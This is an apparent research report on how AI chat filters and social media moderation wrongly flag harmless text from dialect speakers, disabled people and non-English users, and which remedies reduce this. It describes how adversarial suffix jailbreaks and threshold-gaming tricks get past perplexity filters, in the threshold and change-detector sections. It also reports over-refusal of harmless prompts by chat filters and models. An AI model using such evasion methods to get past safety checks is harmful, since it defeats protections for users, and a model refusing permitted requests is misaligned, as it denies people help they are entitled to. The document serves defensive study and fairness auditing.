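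Dictation might cause a different problem for people with speech impairments. Speech recognisers tend to favour probable word sequences, so their mistakes can read naturally. "How do I feed my sister's cat?" might become "How do I beat my sister's cat?" A perplexity filter would probably pass the second question, but a harm classifier might flag it. No one seems to have measured how either kind of filter handles such errors.

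### Timing, switches and screen readers

Bot detectors look for signs that a program rather than a person is using a website. *CAPTCHA Accessibility*, a page by GeeTest, which sells such software, lists mouse movements, the browser environment and network reputation among these signs.

Disabled people's use of a computer could look automated. A blind person who navigates by keyboard may never move the mouse. An eye tracker that selects a letter after a one-second gaze can produce very even timing, and a communication aid may insert a whole sentence at once. Someone who types five words a minute needs six minutes to enter a 30-word question, and may submit it several times if the page times out. There seem to be no public figures on how often detectors misclassify such behavior as automation.

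The difficulty of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to check for humans, is well documented. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) describes how they lock disabled people out. Last Call Media reports that screen reader users surveyed by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, found CAPTCHAs by far the most troublesome. This is strong evidence of a barrier but weak evidence of false positives, because a website might show the puzzle to blind and sighted visitors equally often, and the blind visitors would still be the ones who could not get past it.

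Disabled users can also find it harder to contest a mistake. Stanford University's *Accessibility for Trust and Safety Flows* describes apps with inconsistent screen reader support and screens that offer no way back. Some users avoid updating an app once they find a version that works, and a detector could flag the old version as suspicious.

A filter that reads only text receives none of these signals, but the two kinds of error can still add up on one account. If a person resubmits a message that a text filter flagged, a service that counts flags may count it twice, and the repetition may look automated.

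### TikTok's rules on disabled creators

In 2019, TikTok was deliberately limiting the audience for disabled people's videos. Köver and Reuter obtained its moderation rules and described them in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org. The rules listed autism, Down syndrome and facial disfigurement as examples of conditions that made people vulnerable to bullying. Human moderators had to mark such users' videos "Risk 4", which made a video visible only in the country where the user had uploaded it. For a German user, that reduced the potential audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million.

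TikTok stopped recommending a video in its main feed after a certain number of views if it considered the user especially vulnerable. It applied this limit automatically to a list of 24 accounts, which included fat and LGBTQ people as well as disabled people. Moderators had about half a minute to decide whether someone had a condition listed in the rules. The rules were in force until at least September 2019. TikTok said that it had meant well, that the approach was never a long-term solution and that it had since replaced the rules.

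The case shows that a platform can restrict disabled people in the name of safety, but it is not evidence about anomaly detection, because no software measured how unusual a video was. The rules listed the conditions, and moderators judged which users had them. When a moderator correctly identified an autistic user, the restriction was deliberate policy, so a better model or calibration sample would not have prevented it.

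### What a proper test would need

A direct test would need harmless prompts that disabled people had typed or dictated with their usual equipment, before any spelling correction. Each writer would confirm what the prompt meant and approve a version in standard English. Researchers could then run both versions through the same filters. A test of bot detectors would also need records of timing and input devices. *DisaBench* (2026) offers a partial model. Disability experts helped create it, people with lived experience annotated it, and it includes both harmless and adversarial prompts.

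The test would also need a lot of people. Suppose a filter flags 1% of harmless messages in general and 3% of those by people with dyslexia. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 770 independent messages per group. But one person's messages tend to pass or fail together. If each person contributes m messages whose results have a correlation of ρ, the required number is multiplied by

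1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person sent 20 messages, and the correlation between messages from the same person were 0.1, the test would need about 2,200 messages from 110 people in each group. Someone who types five words a minute would take 80 minutes to write 20 messages of 20 words each.

Gaines and Vertanen say that practical, ethical and privacy concerns make real text from communication aid users hard to obtain. Few people use some of these devices, and their messages may reveal a diagnosis and who wrote them, even without a name. People with aphasia or dementia may also need help to understand what they are agreeing to.

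Artificial data avoids these problems but may not be realistic enough. Cong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of large language models*, had GPT-4o-mini write imitations of aphasic speech. About half of their raters could not reliably tell the imitations from real examples, but the raters disagreed widely. Even convincing imitations could be more predictable than real aphasic speech, in which case testing a perplexity filter on them would make it look fairer than it is.

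A company could search its own logs for people who seem disabled, but that would mean guessing at their medical conditions without asking. Groves points out in *should we detect screen readers is the wrong question* that websites also have no reliable way to tell that a visitor uses a screen reader. Roselli (2014) reports in *On Screen Reader Detection* that 78% of screen reader users surveyed were very or somewhat comfortable with detection, and figures from another survey in Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *Analytics Tools Can't Track Screen Readers* add up to about 63%.

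The National Federation of the Blind's *Access Technology Detection as an App Permission* suggests letting users approve detection of their access technology app by app, with developers disclosing any functions they would block as a result. A study of filters could similarly ask users for permission. The volunteers might not be typical, though, because people who have already had trouble with automated checks may be the least willing to tell a company that they are disabled.

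## What do platform moderation records show about wrongful removals?

Social media platforms remove harmless posts, and the evidence suggests that they remove more from speakers of some languages and members of some minorities than from other people. But hardly any of this evidence gives a false positive rate, because outsiders can't see how many harmless posts a platform left up.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million moderation decisions that eight platforms had filed in an EU database for the second half of 2025. Each entry describes the decision but leaves out the post, so nobody can use the database to check which removals were mistakes. Researchers have instead had to rely on access granted by the companies, interviews with moderators and surveys of users.

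### How a harmless post gets removed

The Kiswahili word "shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but more likely means "gay" in Kenya. The example comes from *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), one of several studies by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit.

Suppose a Tanzanian woman captions a photo "shoga yangu", meaning "my friend". If Kenyans labelled most of the platform's training examples, its classifier may give the caption a fairly high score for abuse, but not high enough to remove the post automatically. The post then goes to a human reviewer, probably in Nairobi, where the outsourcing firms that moderate Kiswahili hire only Kenyans. Moderators in the CDT studies described reviewing 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves about 30 to 40 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. The reviewer reads "shoga" as an insult and removes the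 post, and the woman's account gets a strike, which stays if she doesn't appeal. The reviewer's decision may also become a training example, which would make the classifier score similar captions higher.

Other errors happen without anyone misreading a post. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, an outsourced worker for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, copied terms from a US Treasury list into a list of blocked hashtags. The Treasury's list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, so #AlAqsa disappeared from search results. People had mostly used the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

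Content creators in North Africa noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which Arabic speakers use in prayer and to express joy. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) cites a researcher at a social media company who said this could happen when nobody who knows the phrase is present during a model's training. This is an informed guess, but the suggested cause resembles the learned associations behind dialect bias in toxicity classifiers.

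None of these errors depends on the text being improbable. "Allah Akbar" is so common that a language model reasonably competent in Arabic should assign it a high probability, and a perplexity filter would probably pass it.

To avoid moderation, some Arabic speakers leave out the dots that distinguish letters, stretch words or replace letters with numbers. This may get a harmless political post past a harm classifier, but it also makes the text less probable. If they wrote the same way to a chatbot with a perplexity filter, they would be more likely to get flagged.

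### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The most detailed inside account comes from the consultancy BSR (2022), which Meta hired after its Oversight Board asked for an independent check for bias in Arabic and Hebrew moderation. Between September 2021 and April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta staff and people affected by the moderation, analysed cases in both languages, and examined individual removals and account restrictions. It published no sample sizes or error rates, saying Meta's data was not reliable enough to disclose in detail.

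BSR found that Arabic speakers in Israel and Palestine faced more wrongful enforcement per user than Hebrew speakers. Meta's systems also proactively flagged Arabic posts as potential violations at a significantly higher rate than Hebrew posts. Meta more often left up Hebrew posts that broke its rules.

A large part of the explanation is that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Hebrew speakers therefore had no posts wrongly flagged by such a classifier, but they didn't get its protection either. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis.

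The comparison per user is not a comparison of false positive rates. The two are related by

wrongful removals per user = harmless posts per user × false positive rate

If the average Arabic speaker posted three times as much as the average Hebrew speaker during the crisis, Arabic speakers would have had three times as many wrongful removals per user even if the false positive rates were identical. BSR also had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules.

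It did find plausible reasons for a real difference in accuracy. Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably worse at Palestinian Arabic than at more common dialects, partly because they were trained on decisions by reviewers who did not understand it. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who spoke another dialect. Cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta did not have enough reviewers in either language.

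The rules themselves also had an unequal effect. Meta penalised praise of designated terrorist organisations especially heavily and made no exception for praising what such an organisation did as a government. Hamas governed Gaza, so some ordinary political comment there broke the rules. A classifier that applied the rules perfectly would still have removed it. BSR found no evidence that Meta intended to disadvantage anyone and described the bias as unintentional.

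Meta (2025) reports in its final update that it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. In November 2024, it launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no figures, and the system depends on software identifying the dialect correctly. Meta has stopped work on BSR's recommendation to tell users more precisely why they received a strike for a post. BSR made that recommendation partly so that users could make better-informed appeals.

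### Four languages outside the West

The CDT studies suggest that platforms often send posts to the wrong reviewers. For the Maghrebi study, which covers the Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, Elswah surveyed 111 users, held five focus groups and interviewed 14 people, six of whom were current or former moderators. Moderators at both Meta and TikTok said they had to judge posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect. Even neighbouring countries use some words differently. "Qar'a", for example, means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. One moderator blamed most mistakes on a lack of understanding of the language.

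The Kiswahili study drew on 23 interviews and a survey of 143 users in Kenya and Tanzania. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) then compared both languages with Tamil and with Quechua, a group of Indigenous South American languages. Its combined survey covered 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

| Language | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about removal | Problem with human review |
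|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8% | 77.5% | Some reviewers saw only machine translations into English and did not know the original language |
| Quechua | 42.2% | 69% | A few speakers handled varieties that differ greatly |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4% | 62% | Reviewers handled dialects from across the Arab world |
| Kiswahili | 22.4% | 49.6% | Mostly Kenyans reviewed posts from other countries too |

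The gap between Tamil and Kiswahili speakers is too large to be chance alone, but it could reflect differences in what people posted, their politics or the platforms they used. The survey also included correct removals, and the respondents were not a random sample. About two thirds of the Tamil speakers who had lost content thought the platform was trying to silence them, but they could not see why the system had acted.

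A low removal rate can also be a sign of neglect. A Tanzanian creator repeatedly reported a Facebook account impersonating a relative. The account stayed up for a month, until she emailed someone she knew at Meta, and it was removed within two hours. She believed Meta had ignored her reports because the account was in Swahili. Some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua rather than Spanish because they found that platforms often didn't moderate Quechua. Many of them use both languages, so some of the removals they reported may have been of Spanish posts.

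The strongest finding of these studies is a mismatch between reviewers and posts in the moderation process. Moderators for different companies and regions described it from direct experience, but the number of wrongful removals it causes is unknown.

### Whose posts and accounts disappear

Some groups report more removals than others even within one country. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 adults in the United States whether, in the past year, a platform had taken down their content or account for reasons they disagreed with. The researchers recruited extra minority and conservative participants.

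| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

Black participants were more likely than white participants to have lost an account (16% compared with 10%). The difference in content removals was not statistically significant.

People may disagree with a removal that was correct, so Haimson and colleagues analysed how 207 conservative, transgender or Black people described the removal of their content. Fourteen of the 66 transgender participants had content removed as "adult" although it seemed to follow the platform's rules, compared with two of the 70 conservatives. Some of these posts were about gender-affirming surgery, a context in which Facebook explicitly allowed nudity. Fourteen of the conservatives had posts removed that the researchers considered clearly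 false, compared with two of the transgender participants. Of the 100 Black participants, 11 had posts about racism or racial justice removed.

Two groups can therefore both report many removals but have very different shares of wrongful ones. However, the researchers could not see the original posts and relied on participants' accounts. They also disclosed that they were all politically liberal, which matters when judging which removals were justified.

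In 2019, Facebook researchers found that a proposed automated system for Instagram was 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users'. According to the press report that Haimson and colleagues cite, managers halted the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The 50% figure, too, covers all disabled accounts, not just those disabled wrongly.

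### What European law makes platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act should eventually provide better numbers. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) sets out the relevant reporting duties. Article 15 requires providers to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official EU language. The official reporting template calls for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and an explanation of how the provider calculated them. Recall means the detection rate.

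Very large platforms must publish content moderation reports twice a year, according to CADE Project's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*. The first reports in the common format came out in February 2026 and the second batch in August, according to the moderation company Checkstep.

In the first round, all eight social media platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined had problems with the format, timing, consistency or completeness of their data. Some gave different information in their reports than in the EU database. Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025) had earlier concluded that the reports were not delivering the promised transparency.

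Even complete reports would miss many of the people in the studies above, because Article 42 doesn't require separate figures for languages that aren't official in the EU, such as Arabic, Tamil, Kiswahili and Quechua. It also doesn't require figures for dialects of official languages, so a platform could report high accuracy in German while making many mistakes in Bavarian.

Precision, here the share of removals that were correct, is also easy to misread. Turning it into a false positive rate requires the number of harmless posts the system examined:

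false positive rate = removals × (1 − precision) / harmless posts

Here are two imaginary languages with the same precision:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Automatic removals | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Wrongful removals | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |

A harmless post in language B is five times as likely to be removed, but the precision figures look equally good. To reveal the difference, the platform would also have to publish the number of harmless posts in each language, or an estimate from a random sample.

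The choice of sample also affects the other two figures. If a platform checks only posts that its system removed, the sample contains no violations that the system missed. Recall is then 100% however many violations stayed up, and accuracy equals precision. The explanation of the method may therefore be more useful to a reader than the percentages. For example, two platforms' figures for Polish can't be compared unless both drew their samples in the same way.

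### Why successful appeals don't measure errors

Appeals can reveal wrongful removals because somebody checks the decision again. Under the Digital Services Act, users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. That rate can't be applied to all removals, because only a tiny share of decisions reach these bodies and people are more likely to pursue a case they think they can win.

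The effect is easy to calculate. Let w be the share of removals that are wrong, a the chance that a user appeals a wrongful removal and b the chance that a user appeals a correct one. If the appeal reviewers always decide correctly, the reversal rate is

wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts from each of two groups, and 10% of the removals in each group are wrong. People in the first group appeal 40% of wrongful removals, while people in the second appeal only 10%. Both groups appeal 5% of correct removals.

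| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful appeals | 400 | 100 |
| Unsuccessful appeals | 450 | 450 |
| Reversal rate | 47% | 18% |
| Wrongful removals never corrected | 600 | 900 |

The reversal rate makes the platform look much less accurate for the first group, although its error rate is the same for both groups. The second group is worse off because more of its members never get their posts back.

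Appeals can also repeat the original mistake. If appeals from the second group go to reviewers who also don't know the dialect, and half of the valid appeals fail, the reversal rate drops to 9%. A reader might take that as evidence that the platform's removals are nearly always right.

There seem to be no published figures on how often speakers of different languages appeal, but there is good reason to expect a difference. About 58% of the Maghrebi survey's respondents did not trust social media companies with their content, and many of the people BSR spoke to felt helpless against Meta. Someone who expects to lose, or who gets only a vague explanation, has less reason to appeal. Meta lifts a strike when an appeal succeeds, but BSR found that strikes from wrongful removals in May 2021 remained on the accounts of users who had not appealed.

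In their European transparency reports, platforms record the outcomes of internal appeals in a separate section from their disclosures about automated tools, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. A reader who sees that a platform reversed thousands of decisions may therefore be unable to tell how many of them a classifier made.

### From public posts to private prompts

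AI chat filters could easily make similar mistakes if a developer hires people to label prompts in dialects they don't speak, or trains a filter on its own past decisions. Strikes from wrongful removals also closely resemble the risk scores that lead OpenAI to apply extra checks to an account. In both systems, an early error can make later ones more harmful.

The error rates and the ranking of groups in the platform studies don't apply to anomaly-based AI filters. Many platform removals concern nudity, copyright or praise of banned organisations, and some start with a report from another user, which can't happen to a private prompt. The studies also don't separate a post's subject from the way it is written, so they can't show how a perplexity filter would treat the same people.

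Mistakes by chat filters are also harder to notice. When a platform removes a popular post, its author and followers may complain. Users in the Maghreb worked out together that Instagram was hiding a common phrase. A chatbot user sees only their own refusals, and may not notice if the filter switches models or weakens an answer without a notice.

There is no public record of chat filters comparable to the European database. Article 42 covers very large platforms and search engines, not chatbots as such, and Anthropic and OpenAI describe overall flag rates without breaking them down by language. No major chatbot developer seems to publish the false positive rates of its live filters by language.

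Chat filters are easier for researchers to test than social network moderation. Anyone with access can send the same harmless question in ten languages and compare the responses. Azime and colleagues in effect did this when they found that Claude Fable 5 returned no verdict more often in African languages than in English. The same test on a social network would require publishing thousands of posts and waiting to see which ones disappeared. Account-level penalties are harder to test on either kind of service, because a researcher whose prompts or posts keep getting flagged may lose the account.

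## Which changes reduce unequal flagging, and what security do they cost?

The safest change available now is to send flagged prompts to a more accurate check instead of refusing them. Retraining a harm classifier can nearly eliminate its unequal flagging, but it doesn't fix the same problem in filters that use a perplexity score. Changing the flagging thresholds helps some groups, and how much security this loses depends on how unusual the attacks are.

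### A broader calibration sample

The simplest fix is to add harmless messages in the affected varieties to the calibration sample. For a perplexity filter, this changes the threshold but not anyone's score. The table uses the earlier assumptions that log perplexity averages 0.56 nats higher for AAE than for standard English, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. It adds a hypothetical attack that averages 3.5 nats higher than standard English, with the same spread.

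| Threshold flags 1% of | Standard English flagged | AAE flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 1.0% | 3.9% | 88% |
| A sample that is one tenth AAE | 0.8% | 3.1% | 86% |
| A sample that is half AAE | 0.4% | 1.6% | 79% |
| AAE | 0.2% | 1.0% | 73% |

Including African American English (AAE) in the sample hardly helps AAE writers when its share is small. A large share helps them, but only because the filter flags less of everything, and the ratio between the two groups' flagging rates grows.

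The loss of detection could be smaller in practice. Nearly 90% of the suffix attacks that Alon and Kamfonas tested had a perplexity above 1,000, so a filter would still catch most of them if its threshold rose from 400 to 700, an increase of 0.56 nats. It would miss most fluent attacks at either threshold. The extra risk comes from attacks with perplexities between 400 and 700, which are only slightly stranger than ordinary text.

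Detectors that measure distance inside a model can benefit more from new samples, because the samples change the mean and covariance used to compute every score. Adding 20 Swahili samples could therefore stop one detector from flagging nearly all harmless Swahili text, but it may also make attacks in Swahili look more normal.

### A separate threshold for each group

A service could instead give AAE its own threshold, 0.56 nats higher than the one for standard English. In the model above, the false positive rate would then be 1% for both groups. But the higher threshold would apply to every prompt the service labels as AAE, including those from attackers.

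An attacker who writes the whole prompt in AAE gains little on average, because the dialect uses up the allowance. The danger is an attacker who gets the AAE label with a few dialect words that barely raise the perplexity, which lowers the detection rate for that attacker's prompts from 88% to 73%. The attacker can also concentrate the allowance in one part of the prompt. Over 100 tokens it totals 56 nats, enough to make each token of a 20-token suffix 2.8 nats more surprising. A windowed filter would limit this, because each window has to pass separately.

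*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar attack on a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers. The model scored Hindi text higher than English text with the same meaning, so the researchers gave each language its own threshold, set to accept half of the material in that language. They then put an English wrapper around Hindi content. A language identifier labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English, so the more lenient English threshold applied to them, and acceptance rose from 50% to 75%. They tested only one model and one language pair, but the attack required no special skill.

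Separate thresholds also require the service to infer each person's dialect. Yang's classifier identified AAE almost perfectly from a model's hidden states, but its inputs were whole reasoning problems in only two varieties. A real message might be four words long or contain a single dialect feature. If the service recognised 80% of AAE messages, the false positive rate for AAE would be about 1.6% instead of 1%. To treat people equally, the service would also have to infer something closely related to race for every message. Users could declare their dialect instead, but they couldn't prove it as they can the credentials that verification schemes check, and attackers could declare one too.

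Setting a separate threshold for each language can sometimes improve detection. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, tested detectors for watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written. In one case, a threshold shared by 11 languages caught none of the watermarked text, even though watermarked text outscored ordinary text about 99% of the time. Separate thresholds caught 80%. They helped much less where the scores separated the two kinds of text less well. A perplexity filter could benefit in the same way if one language's high scores had forced the operator to set a loose threshold for all languages.

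Equal error rates don't guarantee equal service, however. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied systems that classify a user's request and pass it to a person if they are not confident enough. They gave each of 51 languages its own threshold, aiming for a 5% error rate among the requests handled automatically. English requests still got an automatic answer 17 to 19 percentage points more often than the average for the other languages. The study did not test safety filters, but if a filter distinguishes attacks from harmless text less well in some languages, equalising its false positive rates could leave speakers of those languages with less protection.

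Each threshold also needs enough data. In the same study, thresholds fitted to a few hundred examples missed the 5% target about half the time. For a perplexity filter, suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among n harmless messages. The chance that the true false positive rate is above 1% is

0.99ⁿ

if the messages are independent. Keeping that chance below 10% takes 230 messages per variety, and a target rate of 0.1% takes about 2,300. Messages from the same person tend to resemble one another, so the real requirement would be higher.

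### Looking for a change within the prompt

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, propose a detector that looks for the point where an attack begins. It uses entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. The detector first calculates the median entropy, μ, and a measure of spread, σ, from the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions that come before the user's message. For each token t in the message, with entropy Hₜ, it then calculates

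Zₜ = (Hₜ − μ) / σ

and updates a running total that cannot fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The detector flags a prompt if a running total passes a threshold. A brief rise in entropy adds to the total, but the tokens after it usually bring the total back down. A suffix that keeps entropy high keeps adding to it. The constant k, which is zero in the main experiments, controls how much of a rise the detector ignores.

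The main test used six open models, each with 1,012 suffix attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexity matched that of the fluent attacks. A single perplexity score for the whole prompt did no better than chance. The change detector had a higher F1 score than the best windowed perplexity filter on all six models, though the difference on one was tiny. F1, which weights precision and the detection rate equally, ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 for the change detector and from 0.74 to 0.83 for the filter.

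A second test is more relevant to people whose ordinary writing has high perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept the same attacks but chose harmless prompts with two or three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks.

| Harmless perplexity, relative to fluent attacks | Change detector: harmless flagged | Change detector: attacks caught | Windowed filter: harmless flagged | Windowed filter: attacks caught |
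|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 29% | 84% | 37% | 82% |
| Twice | 20% | 83% | 49% | 80% |
| Three times | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |

In the last row, the windowed filter was useless because it flagged almost everything. The change detector still worked well, which supports the idea that a change within the prompt is a better sign of this kind of attack than a high score. But the test used new thresholds for each row, so it doesn't show how a filter with a fixed threshold would perform on a new group of users. The test also excluded Swahili and Finnish because of extreme tokenisation effects, which may have left out some of the people most at risk. A filter that wrongly flags 18% of harmless prompts is far too inaccurate to justify refusing flagged prompts outright.

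Neither test included dialect. The detector compares each token with the system prompt, not with the start of the user's own message, so it could flag a message written in the same dialect throughout as an attack. Yang found that AAE raised average entropy by 0.29 nats. If σ were 1.45 nats and standard English averaged a Z of zero, each token of an AAE message would add 0.2 to the total on average. After 100 tokens the total would be about 20, the same as after a 20-token attack suffix with an average Z of 1.

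Setting k to 0.5 would cancel such a small drift, but it lowered the F1 score on all six models, only slightly on some and from 0.80 to 0.70 on one. Another option is to take the baseline from the start of the user's message. That would help someone who writes in dialect throughout, but not someone who switches languages halfway, and an attacker could raise the baseline by starting with strange text.

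### Retraining a classifier

A small amount of dialect in the training data may improve a harm classifier considerably. *Not Safe for All* retrained the type of classifier used in NSFW-T on different mixtures of standard English and five dialects, keeping the training set the same size and running each version with ten random seeds. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group of prompts it handled worst.

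| Training data | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Average gap in false positive rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | 68% | 17 | 11.5 |
| 0.5% dialect | 85% | 20 | 5.2 |
| 0.5% dialect, balanced sampling | 91% | 17 | 3.0 |
| 1% dialect | 99.5% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 99.95% | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Balanced sampling draws each training batch equally from 12 groups (harmful and harmless prompts in each variety), so the classifier trains on the few dialect prompts many times without any new ones being added. The rise from 85% to 91% could easily be chance, given how much the results varied between seeds. The step to 1% dialect prompts is more convincing, and it requires very little data. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so 0.5% is roughly 20 dialect prompts and 1% is roughly 40.

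This remedy did not measurably weaken security. The average gap in detection rates between dialect and standard English was under 0.1 points in every version, and overall accuracy rose from 95% with standard English alone to 100% with equal shares of each.

The task was unusually easy, though. The harmless prompts came from photograph captions and the harmful ones from a different collection, so the classifier may have learned to tell the collections apart. A language model wrote all the dialect prompts. Forty examples might help much less with the varied, misspelled and half-finished messages that people send.

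Retraining of this kind works for a trained classifier but not for a perplexity filter, which doesn't use harm labels. The equivalent for a perplexity filter would be to train its language model on more dialect text, so that it assigned dialect a higher probability. In principle this is better for security than raising the threshold, because a gibberish suffix would stay about as improbable as before. It would be easy to try on the filter that Boreiko and colleagues built from counts of token pairs, since an operator could add counts from dialect text.

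### What happens after a flag

A false positive does much less harm if it leads to another check. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Anthropic's safeguards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last column shows how many serious weaknesses people found when they tried to break each version.

| Version | Computing cost, relative to the first | Production traffic refused | Weaknesses per million attempts |
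|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, beginning with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Reading the prompt and answer together roughly halved both refusals and weaknesses, so better security didn't require more refusals. Testers found few weaknesses in the last three versions (two, five and one), so the differences among those versions are less certain.

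In the final version, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If Anthropic had refused everything the probe flagged, it would have refused about 110 times as many requests as it did. The probe was also more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to refuse requests based on the probe alone.

Cunningham and colleagues don't break down refusals by language in their main text, but *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open multilingual guard model, reports error rates by language group. The false positive rate was well above the English rate in every other group. The smaller of the model's two versions also missed a smaller share of harmful text in every other group than in English, so its threshold was in effect stricter outside English. A service that used such a model as its second check could wrongly refuse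 speakers of other languages more often, even if its first check treated everyone equally.

Requiring two checks to agree usually lets a few more attacks through. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran their change detector on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks, and sent only the suspicious ones to Llama Guard. Based on their precision and detection rates, false positives fell from about 180 with Llama Guard alone to about 140 with both checks, while missed attacks rose from about 110 to about 130. Using both also meant 42% fewer calls to Llama Guard.

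Another option is to paraphrase a flagged prompt and answer the paraphrase. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite prompts that contained adversarial suffixes. Attack success on the model Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as harmful requests with no suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without a suffix. But paraphrasing harmless prompts reduced answer quality by about 10% to 15%, and ChatGPT sometimes answered a prompt instead of rewriting it. The researchers therefore suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can craft a prompt that makes it reproduce the suffix.

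They also tried breaking tokens into smaller pieces before the model reads them, which leaves the user's words unchanged. This reduced the attack's success rate on Vicuna only to 52%, and it made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests that had no suffix. It would affect dialect speakers less than paraphrasing, but it would be a much weaker defence.

A slower path only delays the user. A weaker model gives the user worse answers, and attackers still get whatever help it can provide. Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger is expertise that model lacks, but less sense for suffix attacks, since an older model may be easier to jailbreak.

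The effect of unequal flagging also depends on how long the switch to a weaker model lasts. At the earlier false positive rates of 1% and 3.9%, and assuming independent errors, a 20-message conversation has an 18% chance of at least one false positive in standard English and a 55% chance in AAE. If a single flag moves the rest of the conversation to a weaker model, as Anthropic's default does, a small difference per message becomes a large difference in service. Returning to the stronger model after each flagged message would avoid most of this difference, but would also give an attacker another attempt at the stronger model.

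### Rewriting dialect as standard English

Yao and colleagues found that translating requests into one language before checking them can make treatment more equal across languages. Before translation, with a single threshold of 0.9, their three systems handled English requests automatically 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often than requests in the other language, counting only requests they understood correctly in both. After machine translation into English, the gap was 0.8 to 1.4 points. But most of the requests were short commands to a voice assistant, such as asking the time, which leave little room for misunderstanding.

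Dialect is easier to misread because it looks like standard English. In African American English (AAE), "he be walking to school" means that he regularly walks there, but rewriting it as "he is walking to school" makes it mean that he is walking there now. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models routinely failed to preserve meaning and tone when converting text between AAE and standard English. It also cites research in which African American users found AI writing tools alienating, both when the tools failed to recognise the dialect and when they tried to imitate it.

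*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect collections, points out that spelling also conveys pronunciation, social information and identity. It recommends keeping the original text alongside any standardised version and recording what changed.

A filter that followed that advice by checking a standardised copy and giving the chatbot the original would be vulnerable to suffix attacks. The rewriting model would often drop the suffix, as ChatGPT did in the paraphrasing experiment, so the filter would pass a clean copy and the chatbot would receive the attack. To prevent this, the chatbot would have to answer the rewritten version, including any errors it contained.

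A standardised copy is more useful for a second check by a harm classifier, which judges what the person is asking for. If a classifier flags a question in dialect but passes an accurate translation, the flag was probably a reaction to the dialect. A separate detector would still have to examine the original for suffixes, and the copy could lose some of the original's meaning, including anything harmful.

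### Notice and appeal

A notice is useful if it tells the user what to change or how to get past the mistake. "Your message could not be processed" does neither. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't settle how to explain alarms to users, but their detector could help because it estimates where the suspicious text begins. A service could highlight that passage and offer to answer the question without it. Someone who had pasted in a long tracking link could then delete it, but someone flagged for dialect would learn only that the whole message looked wrong. That user should not have to rewrite the message to get an answer.

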